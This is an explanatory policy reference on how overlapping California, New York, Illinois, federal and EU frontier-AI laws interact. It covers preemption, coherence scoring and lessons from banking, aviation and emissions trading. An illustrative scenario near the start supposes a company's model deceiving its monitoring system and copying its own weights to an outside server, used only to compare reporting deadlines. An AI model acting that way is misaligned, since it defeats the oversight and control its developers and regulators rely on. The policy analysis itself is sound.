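Enforcement differs in smaller ways. Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, while California does not and lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

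### One incident under all five

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act without displacing the state laws. The illustrative company sells a model in Europe and all three states, and training the model took 10^27 operations. At 9am on a Monday, its staff discover that a copy of the model working inside the company has deceived the monitoring system and sent its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a rented server. Nobody is hurt, but they conclude that a catastrophe is now much more likely.

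The American laws cover this kind of deception outside a test, and the European code covers a model that copies itself out of the company. The company must report to Illinois, New York and the Commerce Department by 9am on Thursday and to the European AI Office by Saturday. California allows 15 days. California, Illinois and federal rules would require the company to alert the authorities within 24 hours if anyone's life were in imminent danger.

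One document could meet all these duties if the company sent it by Thursday morning. It would give the date, describe what happened, explain why the incident qualifies and state that it involved internal use. The company would then have to send Europe further reports as it learned more. If it sent nothing until day 13, it would meet California's deadline but could owe $1m each to Illinois and New York and $10m to the federal government. Europe's maximum fine would be $1.5bn, but the code's deadlines are not law, so the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act's duty to report without undue delay.

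The company could also use one safety framework in every jurisdiction if it met the most demanding requirement on each point. Cooley notes that Illinois requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the federal bill does too. The yearly audits they require are nearly identical. Levi and colleagues report that the Illinois auditor must explain any departure from the framework and recommend improvements, and the federal bill requires the same. Having the verifier judge whether the framework is adequate would be additional work.

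A company can comply with all of these duties, but the laws define an incident differently. If a hacker stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would have to report the theft to US federal and EU authorities but not to California, where theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. California applies the same condition to loss of control over a model, so that part of its law probably did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The federal bill has no such condition.

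Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from published audit reports, but officials in different jurisdictions may also disagree about how much to remove. If the Commerce Department decided that a company had removed too much, the company could hardly keep the same passage secret in Illinois, so the most open jurisdiction would in effect set the rule for all of them.

### The dispute over preemption

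In American law, preemption means that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. A federal law that sets a floor overrides only weaker state laws, while one that sets a ceiling also overrides stronger ones.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. President Trump tried again that autumn, asking Republicans to put preemption into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025). The House majority leader doubted that the defence bill was the right place for it.

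Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, made this objection in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025).

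The order's task force started work in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list was still missing in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Even so, the administration influenced two states without winning a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" and that it died in the state senate. Voters did not seem to mind Fiefia's stance. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

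The White House asked Congress in March for a single national standard for AI. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies built AI, but not how people used it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected.

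The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Unlike the June draft's freeze, the ban has no time limit. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws that do not target developers. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties.

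The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California might argue that its law predates the federal one and so imposes nothing new. Developers would reply that the section forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, which makes little sense if existing laws are exempt. The limits of the three areas are also uncertain. Read literally, Section 9(b) would not stop a state from making developers strictly liable for harm or limiting the size of training runs, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or a report.

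On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes Section 9(b) to a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and she would have to reintroduce it. Even with their new majority, Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill. They will need some Republican support, and those Republicans may demand a ceiling in return.

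### Who would decide which law is stricter

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The courts would decide unless the revised bill names somebody else. A developer could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, or wait for the state to sue and argue that the federal law had overridden it. Courts might disagree, and companies would not know which rules applied until appeals ended.

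Courts would also have to compare the state laws with the federal bill duty by duty, because no state law is clearly stronger or weaker than the bill as a whole. Illinois has annual audits, while the federal bill would have the largest companies' plans assessed every six months. The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, but the states require frameworks from some companies that the bill would exempt.

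Congress could give the decision to a federal agency instead. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which protects bank customers' privacy, a federal agency decides whether a state law gives people greater protection and therefore stays in force. This would be faster, but the obvious agency for AI is the Commerce Department, which Trump has already told to look for onerous state laws. Its decisions could also change with each president. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew California's permission to set stricter rules on cars' greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 and restored it in 2022. Congress then revoked newer permissions in 2025.

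A simpler test would let any state duty stand if a company could obey both it and the federal law. A company that reported to the federal government within 72 hours could send the same report to California and meet its 15-day deadline, so overriding the weaker rule would save only a little paperwork. Courts already apply a similar test when a federal law does not mention preemption, although they also strike down state laws that obstruct the federal law's purpose. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler prefers this approach, provided that Congress first matches the strongest state protections.

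### The case for one rule

Supporters of a single rule first argue that it would cost less. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, cites state online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. Keith reports that Schruers also warns that small companies may leave states whose rules are too hard to follow. Reason likewise expects start-ups to suffer more than large companies.

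This argument is a good one for laws on chatbots, hiring or online safety, which can apply to almost any business. It is weak for the frontier laws because their thresholds exempt small companies from most of the work, and large companies can usually meet several states' requirements with one set of documents.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561bn of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Federal taxes are roughly 18% of national output, so $561bn of revenue would require about $3tn of extra output, a little under 1% of the country's likely output over the decade.

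State laws would have to slow the use of AI a great deal to cost that much. If ten frontier developers each spent $10m a year on each of the three state laws, the total over ten years would be $3bn, or 0.5% of CCIA's figure. CCIA's estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which it counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is not a reasonable guide to what Section 9(b) would save. It also measures effects on the federal budget, which leaves out the harm that those laws might prevent. Some rules could speed adoption by making customers trust AI more.

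Another argument for one rule is that a disaster can start wherever the law is weakest. This matters between countries but less between American states. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the US population, and a developer is unlikely to give up all three markets to avoid writing safety reports. A national law would matter more if it let officials block dangerous models, because a state would struggle to stop a developer in another state from using one internally.

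### The case for several

States can try different rules and learn from one another. California set a 15-day deadline first, and New York and Illinois then chose 72 hours. Illinois also added audits, and the FRONTIER Act includes the 72-hour deadline and a very similar audit. States have also acted faster than Congress, which passed no frontier laws in the roughly ten months when California, New York and Illinois all did. Fiefia, who opposed the proposed three-year freeze, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

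Having several laws also provides some protection against a bad one. If each law has a 30% chance of missing an important danger, three independent laws have less than a 3% chance of all missing it. But each additional law may contain a harmful mistake. If each has a 10% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one such mistake across three laws is 27%. The three state laws share so much of California's wording that they are far from independent, so they provide much less protection than three independent laws would.

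For frontier developers, a federal floor with common reporting forms seems better than a ceiling. It would cover every state and remove most of the duplicated work, and states could still act if the federal rules missed something, though some uncertainty would remain. A ceiling would be easier to justify once Congress had passed a strong law and regulators had shown they could enforce it. The July bill would have imposed the ceiling before anyone knew whether its verifiers could judge a frontier model.

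### Banks and aircraft

No legislature can set minimum or maximum limits for the whole world, but bank supervisors have had common standards since 1988. They agree on these standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has no legal authority over any bank, so each country puts them into its own law. Supervisors wanted banks to have more capital, the money from shareholders and others that absorbs losses, but a country that acted alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. The standards are minimums, so a country may still require more.

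The 1988 agreement required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan counted in full, so $100 of such loans required $8 of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so $100 of them required $4. Bonds from the governments of rich countries required no capital. More than 100 countries adopted these rules, partly because banks from countries with weak supervision found it harder to expand abroad.

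The common formula also spread a mistake. European law continued to treat euro-area governments' bonds as free of risk, so banks could buy Greek bonds without setting capital aside. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, banks in Cyprus lost more than €4bn. A shared compute threshold for AI could fail similarly if it treated every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as safe, because developers could stay just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips.

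Countries can also delay or weaken the standards with few consequences. In 2014 the Basel Committee found the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" but could not penalise it. Governments agreed on the last major set of reforms in 2017, and the United States had still not adopted them at the start of 2026. The EU postponed its own rules on trading risk until 2027, partly to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage. One large country's delay can therefore cause others to delay, even after all have agreed on the standard.

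Aviation relies more on mutual recognition. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept much of each other's work when they approve new aircraft, which saves manufacturers from repeating every test. This works well if the first regulator is careful. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries largely relied on its approval. A flaw in the flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

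China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within a day of its second crash, on 10 March 2019. The EU grounded it on 12 March, and the FAA waited until 13 March. European regulators then did their own review before letting it fly again. Other countries had accepted the FAA's mistaken approval under mutual recognition, but they could correct the mistake because they had kept the power to ground the aircraft themselves. An AI regulator that accepts another country's approval of a model should likewise keep the right to see the test results and to suspend the model on its own authority.

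## Judging whether overlapping measures fit together

After the 737 MAX crashes, European and American regulators both reviewed the aircraft. The duplicated work cost money, but it protected passengers against a second mistake. Measures to contain AI, such as liability, licences, pacing agreements and chip controls, can overlap in the same way. They may support one another or cancel each other's effects. Researchers have developed methods for determining which, though all of them rely heavily on judgement. The best-measured example comes from Europe's carbon market, where adding a second, sensible policy could fail to reduce emissions any further.

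### Contradictions, support and gaps

Measures are consistent if they do not contradict one another, coherent if they support one another, and comprehensive if they leave no important gap. A law that made developers publish every security flaw at once would be inconsistent with one that made them keep flaws secret until they had fixed them. A reporting law and a liability law are coherent to the extent that reports help victims prove their claims. The AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for tests would leave a gap even if the Act fitted with every other law. Suleyman calls for both coherence and comprehensiveness in his tenth step.

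Researchers use "consistency" and "coherence" differently. Rogge and Reichardt (2015), in *Going Beyond Instrument Interactions*, found that most authors who distinguish them treat coherence as the more demanding of the two. But they call the absence of contradictions "weak consistency" and mutual support "strong consistency", and reserve "coherence" for how well governments make and carry out policy. For example, Germany's environment and economics ministries repeatedly fought over who was in charge of energy policy, while Britain and Denmark gave energy and climate to a single department.

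*Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (Howlett and Rayner, 2013) uses "coherence" for the fit among a government's goals, "consistency" for the fit among its tools, and "congruence" for the fit between goals and tools. Separating goals from tools is useful because a clash between tools is usually easier to fix than a clash between goals. A government that wants both compensation for victims and honest incident reports can redesign its rules if lawsuits discourage reporting. Redesigning rules cannot resolve the conflict between wanting China to have fewer chips and wanting to earn more from selling chips there.

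There is some evidence that companies care whether policies contradict one another and whether they will last. Rogge and Schleich (2018) surveyed German manufacturers of renewable energy equipment and found that those that considered government policy consistent and credible spent more on innovation. The link was stronger after accounting for how consistency and credibility affect each other. They found no such link for comprehensiveness or for coherent policymaking. These results are correlational, and companies that are doing well may simply think better of the government. The manufacturers also wanted to sell what the government was promoting, whereas containment requires companies to hold back. Gaps in policy probably matter more for AI than they did for wind turbines, because one gap in an otherwise good set of rules can allow a developer to cause a disaster.

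### Counting goals and instruments

In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has goals.

Suppose a government wants AI companies to spend $6bn more a year on safety and to report 40 more incidents a year. Each step towards tougher liability adds $2bn of safety spending but costs ten reports, because companies fear lawsuits. Each step towards tougher fines for not reporting adds 20 reports and leaves safety spending unchanged. If L and R are the number of steps on liability and reporting, the government needs

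2L = 6

−10L + 20R = 40

The answer is three steps on liability and three and a half on reporting. With liability alone, the government would reach its spending goal but receive 30 fewer reports than before.

A second measure helps only if it is independent, meaning that it affects the two goals, safety spending and incident reporting, in a different proportion from the first. Suppose each step up in liability raises safety spending by $2bn and reduces incident reports by ten, and each step of a tax based on reported incidents does the same. Every combination of the two would then lose ten reports for each $2bn gained, so for this purpose they would work as a single instrument.

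The rule is also a reason not to expect too much of a single measure. American officials and their supporters have wanted chip controls to weaken China's armed forces, preserve the American lead, raise revenue and provide leverage in negotiations, and one set of licences is unlikely to achieve all four.

Howlett and Rayner point out that Tinbergen warned against redundant tools because of their administrative costs, and that he expected complicated policies almost always to mix instruments. Later writers often turned his rule into a stricter recommendation that governments use exactly one tool for each goal. Tinbergen's calculation also assumes that the government knows what each instrument will do. In *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard showed that a government unsure of its instruments' effects should generally use more of them than it has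 goals, much as an investor spreads money over several shares. This is a good reason to use several measures for AI companies, because nobody knows how strongly they will respond to most of those that governments are considering.

### How researchers score interactions

In *Understanding Policy Coherence* (2012), Måns Nilsson of the Stockholm Environment Institute and his colleagues set out a method for judging whether policies fit together. An analyst lists the policies' objectives, compares them in pairs in a table to find those likely to conflict or help each other, and then studies the important pairs in detail. The method also covers policy instruments and their implementation, because conflicts can arise there too. For instance, two laws may require the same audit report and still conflict if one agency wants a passage published and another wants it kept secret. The evidence comes mainly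 from policy documents, earlier research and experts.

Nilsson, Dave Griggs and Martin Visbeck later proposed a seven-point scale in *Map the Interactions between Sustainable Development Goals* (2016). They designed it for the goals that United Nations members adopted in 2015, and their examples are about development:

| Score | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Ending discrimination against women and giving them equal opportunities |
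| +2 | Reinforcing | Electricity powers pumps for irrigation |
| +1 | Enabling | Electric light lets children do homework at night |
| 0 | Consistent | Education for all has little effect on ocean ecosystems |
| −1 | Constraining | Using water more efficiently can limit irrigation |
| −2 | Counteracting | Higher consumption produces more waste |
| −3 | Cancelling | Full protection of a nature reserve rules out public access |

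Each pair needs two scores, because electricity may help schools much more than schools help the electricity supply. In *Towards Systemic and Contextual Priority Setting for Implementing the 2030 Agenda* (2018), Nina Weitz, Nilsson and colleagues scored how progress on each of 34 development targets for Sweden would affect the other 33, which required 1,122 scores. They then used these scores to look for indirect effects, where one target affects another through a third.

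The European Commission explains how well laws fit together rather than scoring them on a scale. Its Better Regulation Guidelines require evaluators to judge whether a law is effective, efficient, relevant, coherent and worth doing at European level. To judge coherence, evaluators consider whether the parts of a law work together (internal coherence) and whether the law fits with other European, national and international rules (external coherence). A "fitness check" does this for a group of related laws and looks for overlaps, gaps and contradictions. Evaluators use evidence including legal texts, data, commissioned studies and consultations. Their explanation is more informative than a number but harder to compare with other evaluations. The Commission also judges laws it proposed itself, although a separate Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the quality of major evaluations.

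The results of all these methods depend on who does the scoring. For example, two people might score the effect of American chip controls on the chance of an AI treaty with China differently. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours presenter, thinks stricter controls would strengthen America's position if it ever wanted such a treaty, so he might give them +1 or +2. Someone who took seriously Beijing's complaint that the controls are meant to keep China behind might give −2. They agree about what the controls do, but disagree about how China would respond. Averaging their scores would give roughly zero, which on this scale represents a view neither of them holds, that the controls hardly affect the chance of a treaty.

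It is therefore better for several people to score each pair separately and to publish their reasons and the range of their scores. Adding up the scores is a mistake, because the scale only ranks interactions. A country with one pair at +3 and another at −3 still has two laws that cannot work together. Rogge and Reichardt add that complete coherence may be impossible and is only a means of making policy more effective. A government could easily achieve it by having only one law, even a weak one.

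### Emissions trading

It is usually hard to tell how much one measure affects another, but the EU's emissions trading system makes this easier because the authorities count every tonne of carbon dioxide it covers. Since 2005, power stations and large factories have had to hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, and companies can trade them or keep them for later years.

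Suppose the limit on emissions is 100m tonnes, and one country subsidises wind farms that replace coal plants emitting 10m tonnes. The coal plants no longer need 10m allowances, so the price falls until other companies buy them. Emissions are still 100m tonnes. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

In 2013, while it was still in the European emissions trading system, Britain began charging power stations for their carbon emissions on top of the price of allowances. By 2015 the extra charge was about £18 a tonne. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to 5% in 2018, and the charge was one of the main reasons. British air became cleaner and the Treasury earned some money. But each tonne that British power stations stopped emitting left an allowance that somebody else could use, so under a truly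 fixed limit the charge would not reduce total emissions across the system.

Europe had too many allowances in those years. Their price fell from nearly €30 in 2008 to under €5 in 2013, when companies held about 2.1bn unused allowances, roughly a full year's limit. The recession and cheap foreign credits caused most of this surplus, but support for renewable energy added to it. Companies could save the spare allowances, so the waterbed effect could take years to appear.

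The EU partly solved the problem with a Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. When companies hold more than 833m unused allowances in total, the EU normally withholds new allowances equal to 24% of that total from auction each year and puts them in the reserve. Since 2023 it has also permanently cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain level. The first cancellation removed about 2.5bn, well over a year of the whole system's emissions, although much of that was the old surplus.

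A country that cuts emissions now adds to the unused allowances and so causes the EU to cancel some. If the surplus stays above the threshold and the EU cancels everything the reserve takes in, the share of a tonne's allowance cancelled after n years is

1 − 0.76^n

After five years this is about 75%. The wind farms in the example would then lead the EU to cancel about 7.5m of the 10m spare allowances, so only about 2.5m tonnes of emissions would move elsewhere. Grischa Perino described this effect in *New EU ETS Phase 4 Rules Temporarily Puncture Waterbed* (2018). The effect is temporary because the reserve stops taking in allowances once the surplus is small enough.

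The reform also made timing important. Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl found in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (2021) that a promise to cut emissions later can increase total emissions. If a country announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years, companies expect allowances to be cheaper then and have less reason to save them. They emit more now, which shrinks the surplus of allowances, so the EU cancels fewer. Since 2018, European law has let a country avoid this by cancelling allowances of its own when it closes a power station.

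A second measure may be useful even with a fixed limit if it makes a lower limit acceptable later. In 2023 the EU nearly doubled the rate at which the limit falls, from 2.2% to 4.3% a year. Cheap wind and solar power, which earlier subsidies had helped to develop, probably made that change easier to agree on.

The waterbed effect also applies to AI chips. Suppose manufacturers can make only a million advanced chips a year and demand is higher. If the United States blocks the sale of 200,000 to China, other customers will buy them, and the total amount of AI training in the world may not fall. That is fine if the only aim is to keep the chips away from China's armed forces, but a government that wants to slow AI down also needs to limit what the other customers do with them. A pause by one company has a similar weakness, since a rival may rent the computing power that the company leaves idle.

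### Measures that work only in combination

Two measures can also fail separately and succeed together. The illustrative company gains $2bn by not waiting, or $0.4bn if all its rivals wait, and it expects to pay $0.5bn for harm if it is liable. Suppose that without liability it would lose nothing in a disaster:

| | Gain from proceeding | Expected cost | Net gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $2bn | $0 | $2bn | Proceeds |
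| Liability alone | $2bn | $0.5bn | $1.5bn | Proceeds |
| Joint waiting alone | $0.4bn | $0 | $0.4bn | Proceeds |
| Both | $0.4bn | $0.5bn | −$0.1bn | Waits |

Liability reduces the company's net gain by $0.5bn and joint waiting reduces it by $1.6bn, whether or not the other measure is in place. The company changes its decision only when its net gain falls below zero, which takes both measures. Someone who tested each measure separately and looked only at the company's decision would therefore conclude that both were useless.

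By the same reasoning, a measure that looked too weak earlier can work when combined with another. The company tempted to break a pacing agreement, for example, would make a net gain of $0.9bn by cheating. If a law also required the wait, with a maximum fine of $1.5bn like the one in the European AI Act, the company would keep to the agreement if it thought the chance of paying that fine was above 60%. That is unrealistic if regulators depend on the company's own reports, but it might be achievable with evaluators working in the building.

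A measure can also undo the others. Suppose Congress required a licence for new models and, as a concession to industry, exempted licensed companies from liability. The expected cost in the last row of the table would fall to zero, so a company with a licence would go ahead. Amodei's plan would avoid this, because companies would stay liable even if they followed every safety rule. Zvi agrees with him that the country needs both regulation and liability, because he thinks liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives.

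But Amodei would keep liability based on fault, under which a careful company owes nothing. If the company could meet the court's standard of care for less than $0.4bn, it would still go ahead when its rivals waited. In this case, strict liability would fit better with a pacing agreement, unless taking care also removed most of the danger.

Taxes and liability are paid from the same assets. If the company paid a $10bn tax in advance and released the model anyway, it would have $40bn left for victims instead of $50bn. The tax is still a much better deterrent than liability, but a government that cares about compensation should set the tax revenue aside for victims.

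### Scoring four pairs of AI measures

The table applies Nilsson's scale to four pairs of measures as they stood in late 2026. It treats preemption as a ceiling, as in Section 9(b) of the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure that becomes stronger | Measure or aim it affects | Score (this reference's judgement) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Incident disclosure | −1 | Companies fear that their reports will help claimants, but can still have to report |
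| Incident disclosure | Liability | +2 | Victims learn whom to sue and have better evidence |
| Joint pacing | Competition under antitrust law | −2 | Rivals stop competing on how fast they improve, though they can still compete on price |
| Antitrust law | Joint pacing | −2 | The risk of triple damages deters agreements on release dates, but joint testing remains possible |
| Chip limits | Revenue from chip sales | −2 | The government loses its 25% share on every sale it refuses |
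| Revenue from chip sales | Chip limits | −1 | The government gains by approving sales, though there is little sign that this has decided any licence |
| Federal preemption | State audits | −3 | States could not impose new audit duties |
| State audits | Federal preemption | +1 | Companies facing several audit laws have more reason to lobby for a single federal rule |

The signs of the scores are more reliable than the exact numbers. A lawyer who defends AI companies might well score liability's effect on disclosure at −2.

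Evidence from medicine suggests that this conflict can be small. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays. Claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too, but telling patients about errors at least did not cause a surge in lawsuits. An AI company has more to fear, because one incident could lead to claims from thousands of businesses.

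Aviation offers a way to reduce the conflict. Pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to a system that NASA runs. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, or stop injured people from suing. A similar rule for AI would remove one reason to hide a near miss without limiting victims' right to sue. It would be more useful than asking companies to cooperate voluntarily and then fining them for what they disclose. Howlett and Rayner cite research by Peter Grabosky that warns against combining voluntary compliance with direct commands in this way.

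The conflict between joint pacing and antitrust law is harder to remove, because antitrust law is meant to keep companies racing to improve their products, while a pacing agreement is meant to slow that race. A supervised exemption would improve the score for antitrust law's effect on pacing, but customers would still get new models later. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that companies would also have to consider trade secrets, export controls, directors' duties and state AI laws, so an antitrust exemption would not remove every legal obstacle.

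The other two pairs would improve with small changes to the law. Replacing the government's 25% share of chip sales with a fixed inspection fee would turn the −1 for revenue into 0. If Congress made federal law a minimum standard, states could keep their audits and the −3 would become 0, or perhaps +1 if federal and state officials shared their findings. A score therefore applies only to a particular version of a law, so it makes little sense to say in general that federal and state regulation conflict.

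### Four plans for AI

Judging pairs is easier than judging a complete plan, in which somebody must decide what comes first, who does it and what happens when two parts collide. Four well-known plans answer these questions with very different levels of detail:

| Plan | Order | Who is responsible | Conflicts between measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Begins with engineers and widens to the public, with no timetable | Often an undefined "we" | Calls for coherence but gives no method |
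| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Three phases, each preparing for the next | National regulators, then new international bodies | Gives international bodies the last word on the main limits |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Three policies at the same time | Mainly the governments of major powers | Considers some, especially between deterrence and secrecy |
| Amodei's proposals (2026) | Three steps in a flexible order | Companies, Congress and governments | Settles how federal law relates to state law and liability |

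*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the London campaign group ControlAI, proposes a plan in phases. In the first, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, license the training of powerful models, and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their computers. Countries would then create an international commission to set common limits, a tribunal to settle disputes and a joint laboratory. They would use advanced AI to transform the economy only in the last phase, once scientists understood how to control it.

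This plan is the clearest of the four about the order of steps and who is responsible for them, and the order is well reasoned. Countries need time to build institutions, so the plan has them stop the race first. But this first phase is also the hardest to achieve politically, and the careful design of the later phases does not help if the United States and China refuse to begin it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage a country that tries to dominate the world through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and want governments to make it a stable form of deterrence. They also want governments to keep chips and dangerous models away from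 terrorists and other rogue actors, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces, for example by making more chips at home.

Rivals can deter each other only if each can see and disrupt the other's projects, but the very good security needed to keep a model from terrorists makes this harder. Hendrycks and his colleagues reduce the tension by directing security mainly at rogue actors and by proposing inspections that reassure rivals. Sabotage would also fit badly with the new US–China incident channel, because accepting attacks as policy would make it much harder for governments to tell an accident from an attack.

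Amodei names who should take each of his three steps and says they need not happen strictly in order. Of the four plans, his addresses conflicts within American law most directly, through his positions on antitrust, liability and state law. His company's lobbying has been less clear. According to a critic cited by Common Dreams, the draft bill the company supported in October would have preempted some state laws.

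In his third step, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he does not fully resolve the conflict between these aims. The controls may give Washington leverage, as Wiblin believes, but only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. If Washington promises to keep them whatever happens, they give Beijing no reason to make a concession.

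His plan also relies on independent evaluators. The American Conservative, in a column hostile to Amodei, reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1bn over five years. If so, Anthropic is choosing and paying the people who check it, as the factories in Gujarat did, although Accenture has a reputation to protect.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. This conflict of interest is a good reason for public officials to control the process, and Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. It is a weaker reason to reject the measures, because a rule can be useful even if the leading company benefits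 from it.

Amodei's five principles cover only safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds a separate proposal on helping workers and sharing the financial benefits of AI. This makes the company's proposals more comprehensive but gives the government more goals, so by Tinbergen's rule the government will need more instruments.

### Why laws rarely arrive as a package

All four plans have several parts meant to work together, but governments usually change policy one piece at a time. Howlett and Rayner call designing a whole set of measures at once "packaging" and repairing an existing set "patching". They think patching is much more common because old measures have supporters who resist losing them.

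Existing policies can change in three ways. In layering, legislators add new rules without removing old ones, as Congress would if it passed the FRONTIER Act with a floor. In drift, the rules stay the same while the world changes, as when cheaper training makes a compute threshold obsolete. In conversion, officials use an old rule for a new purpose, as the Commerce Department did when it used chip export controls to restrict the renting of computing power.

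Each of these can create contradictions or gaps, but patching can also be sensible. The rental rule closed a gap in the chip controls without the delay of writing a new law. When a government patches a rule, it should check related rules at the same time.

Older advice on policy design was to start with the least coercive measure and become stricter only if it failed. DNA screening in the United States developed this way, from voluntary guidance to a condition on federal funding. This approach is reasonable when early failures are small enough to learn from, but dangerous when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. In those cases, governments should have stricter measures ready in advance.

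A crisis can give legislators the chance to adopt a whole package of measures. Wiblin expects that another shocking AI incident could suddenly make politicians far more willing to act, so he wants people to draft good legislation now. He predicts that many legislators will know little about the subject when that happens, and that the public may simply want to punish AI companies. Laws written in the weeks after such an incident are likely to conflict unless somebody has already worked out how they fit together.

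### When overlap is useful

Some duplication is worth keeping. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments need backups, as aircraft do. A second agency would be wasteful only if the first did its job perfectly, and no agency does. If a government removes every overlap, nobody is left to notice when the remaining agency fails.

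Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this kind of reasoning to international institutions in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020). A single organisation would have more political power and save countries from sending experts to many meetings, which small countries can barely afford. But it could be slow to act, and a badly designed one would be hard to replace. It might also have to weaken its rules to persuade enough countries to join. With several organisations, a company or government can look for the most lenient one, but countries can also start a new organisation when an old one is deadlocked.

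They concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than a fragmented system, but that a badly designed one could be worse. They expected fragmentation to continue for some time and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. This is reasonable for AI today, because nobody yet knows which tests or rules work best. It is less convincing for a limit on training, because a single country outside the agreement could defeat the limit's purpose.

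Adding overlapping measures does not always improve safety. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that backups may share the same weakness, that each guard may relax because there are others, and that people may take more risks because they feel protected.

The illustrative company's model has an expected harm of $10bn. Suppose a regulator would block it on noticing the danger but has a 30% chance of missing it, which leaves an expected harm of $3bn. A second regulator with its own tests would catch half of what the first missed, while one that only read the first regulator's report would catch 1%:

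| | Expected harm if the first regulator stays as careful | Expected harm if it relaxes and misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No second regulator | $3bn | Does not apply |
| Second regulator with its own tests | $1.5bn | $2bn |
| Second regulator that reads the first one's report | $2.97bn | $3.96bn |

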